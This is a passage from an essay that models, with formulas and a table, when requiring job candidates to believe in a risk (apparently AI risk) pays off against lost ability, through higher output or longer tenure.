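An employer may accept less able recruits if believing in the risk makes people more useful in the job. Let b be the advantage of a believer over an equally able doubter, in standard deviations of performance. Without a requirement, a share p of the hires believe anyway, so the employer already gets p × b on average. With a perfectly measured requirement, it gets b. The requirement therefore pays for itself when

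b(1 − p) = loss of ability per hire,

or b = loss ÷ (1 − p). In the base case, that is 0.49 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.81. The next table gives the advantage needed at a 10% threshold.

| Case | Perfect test of skill | Validity of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hire | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Ten hires | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Twenty hires | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Ten hires, belief misread as above | 1.18 | 0.47 |

The last row is higher even though the employer loses fewer people. In that case the requirement raises the share of believers by only 27 percentage points, from 40% to 67%, so each believer gained has to be worth more.

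Suppose one standard deviation of performance equals 40% of an average researcher's output. If tests of skill have a validity of 0.4, an employer hiring ten people would need believers to outproduce equally able doubters by about 13% of an average researcher's output. With perfect tests, the difference would have to be about 32%. It is easy to imagine a 13% advantage in a job that involves choosing research questions, where a doubter could spend months on a project she thinks pointless, but harder to imagine one in a job that involves keeping servers running.

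Believers might instead repay the loss by staying longer. Let y₀ be the yearly output of an average hire without the requirement, y₁ the output with it, and t the length of a believer's stay as a multiple of a doubter's. If the two are equally productive while they stay, the requirement breaks even when

t = (1 − p)·y₀ ÷ (y₁ − p·y₀).

With the same value for a standard deviation and a validity of 0.4, y₀ is 1.28 times the average researcher's output and y₁ is 1.20 times. Believers would have to stay about 11% longer than doubters, which is nearly three months if doubters stay for two years. With perfect tests of skill, the figure would be about 24%, or nearly six months.

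Those are modest differences, but the formula counts a post as empty once its holder leaves. If the employer could replace a doubter within a month or two, it would lose much less from each departure, and believers would have to stay considerably longer to make up for their lower average ability. Nobody seems to have measured believers' performance or length of stay, so an employer has to guess both.

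An employer that can guess how much belief is worth doesn't need to require it. If its guess is 0.3 standard deviations of performance, it can add that to each believer's predicted performance and hire the people with the highest totals. It will still choose the believer when two candidates are close, but it can also hire an exceptional doubter, whom a strict requirement would exclude. If the guess is right and the employer can tell who believes, this method does at least as well on average as a strict requirement.
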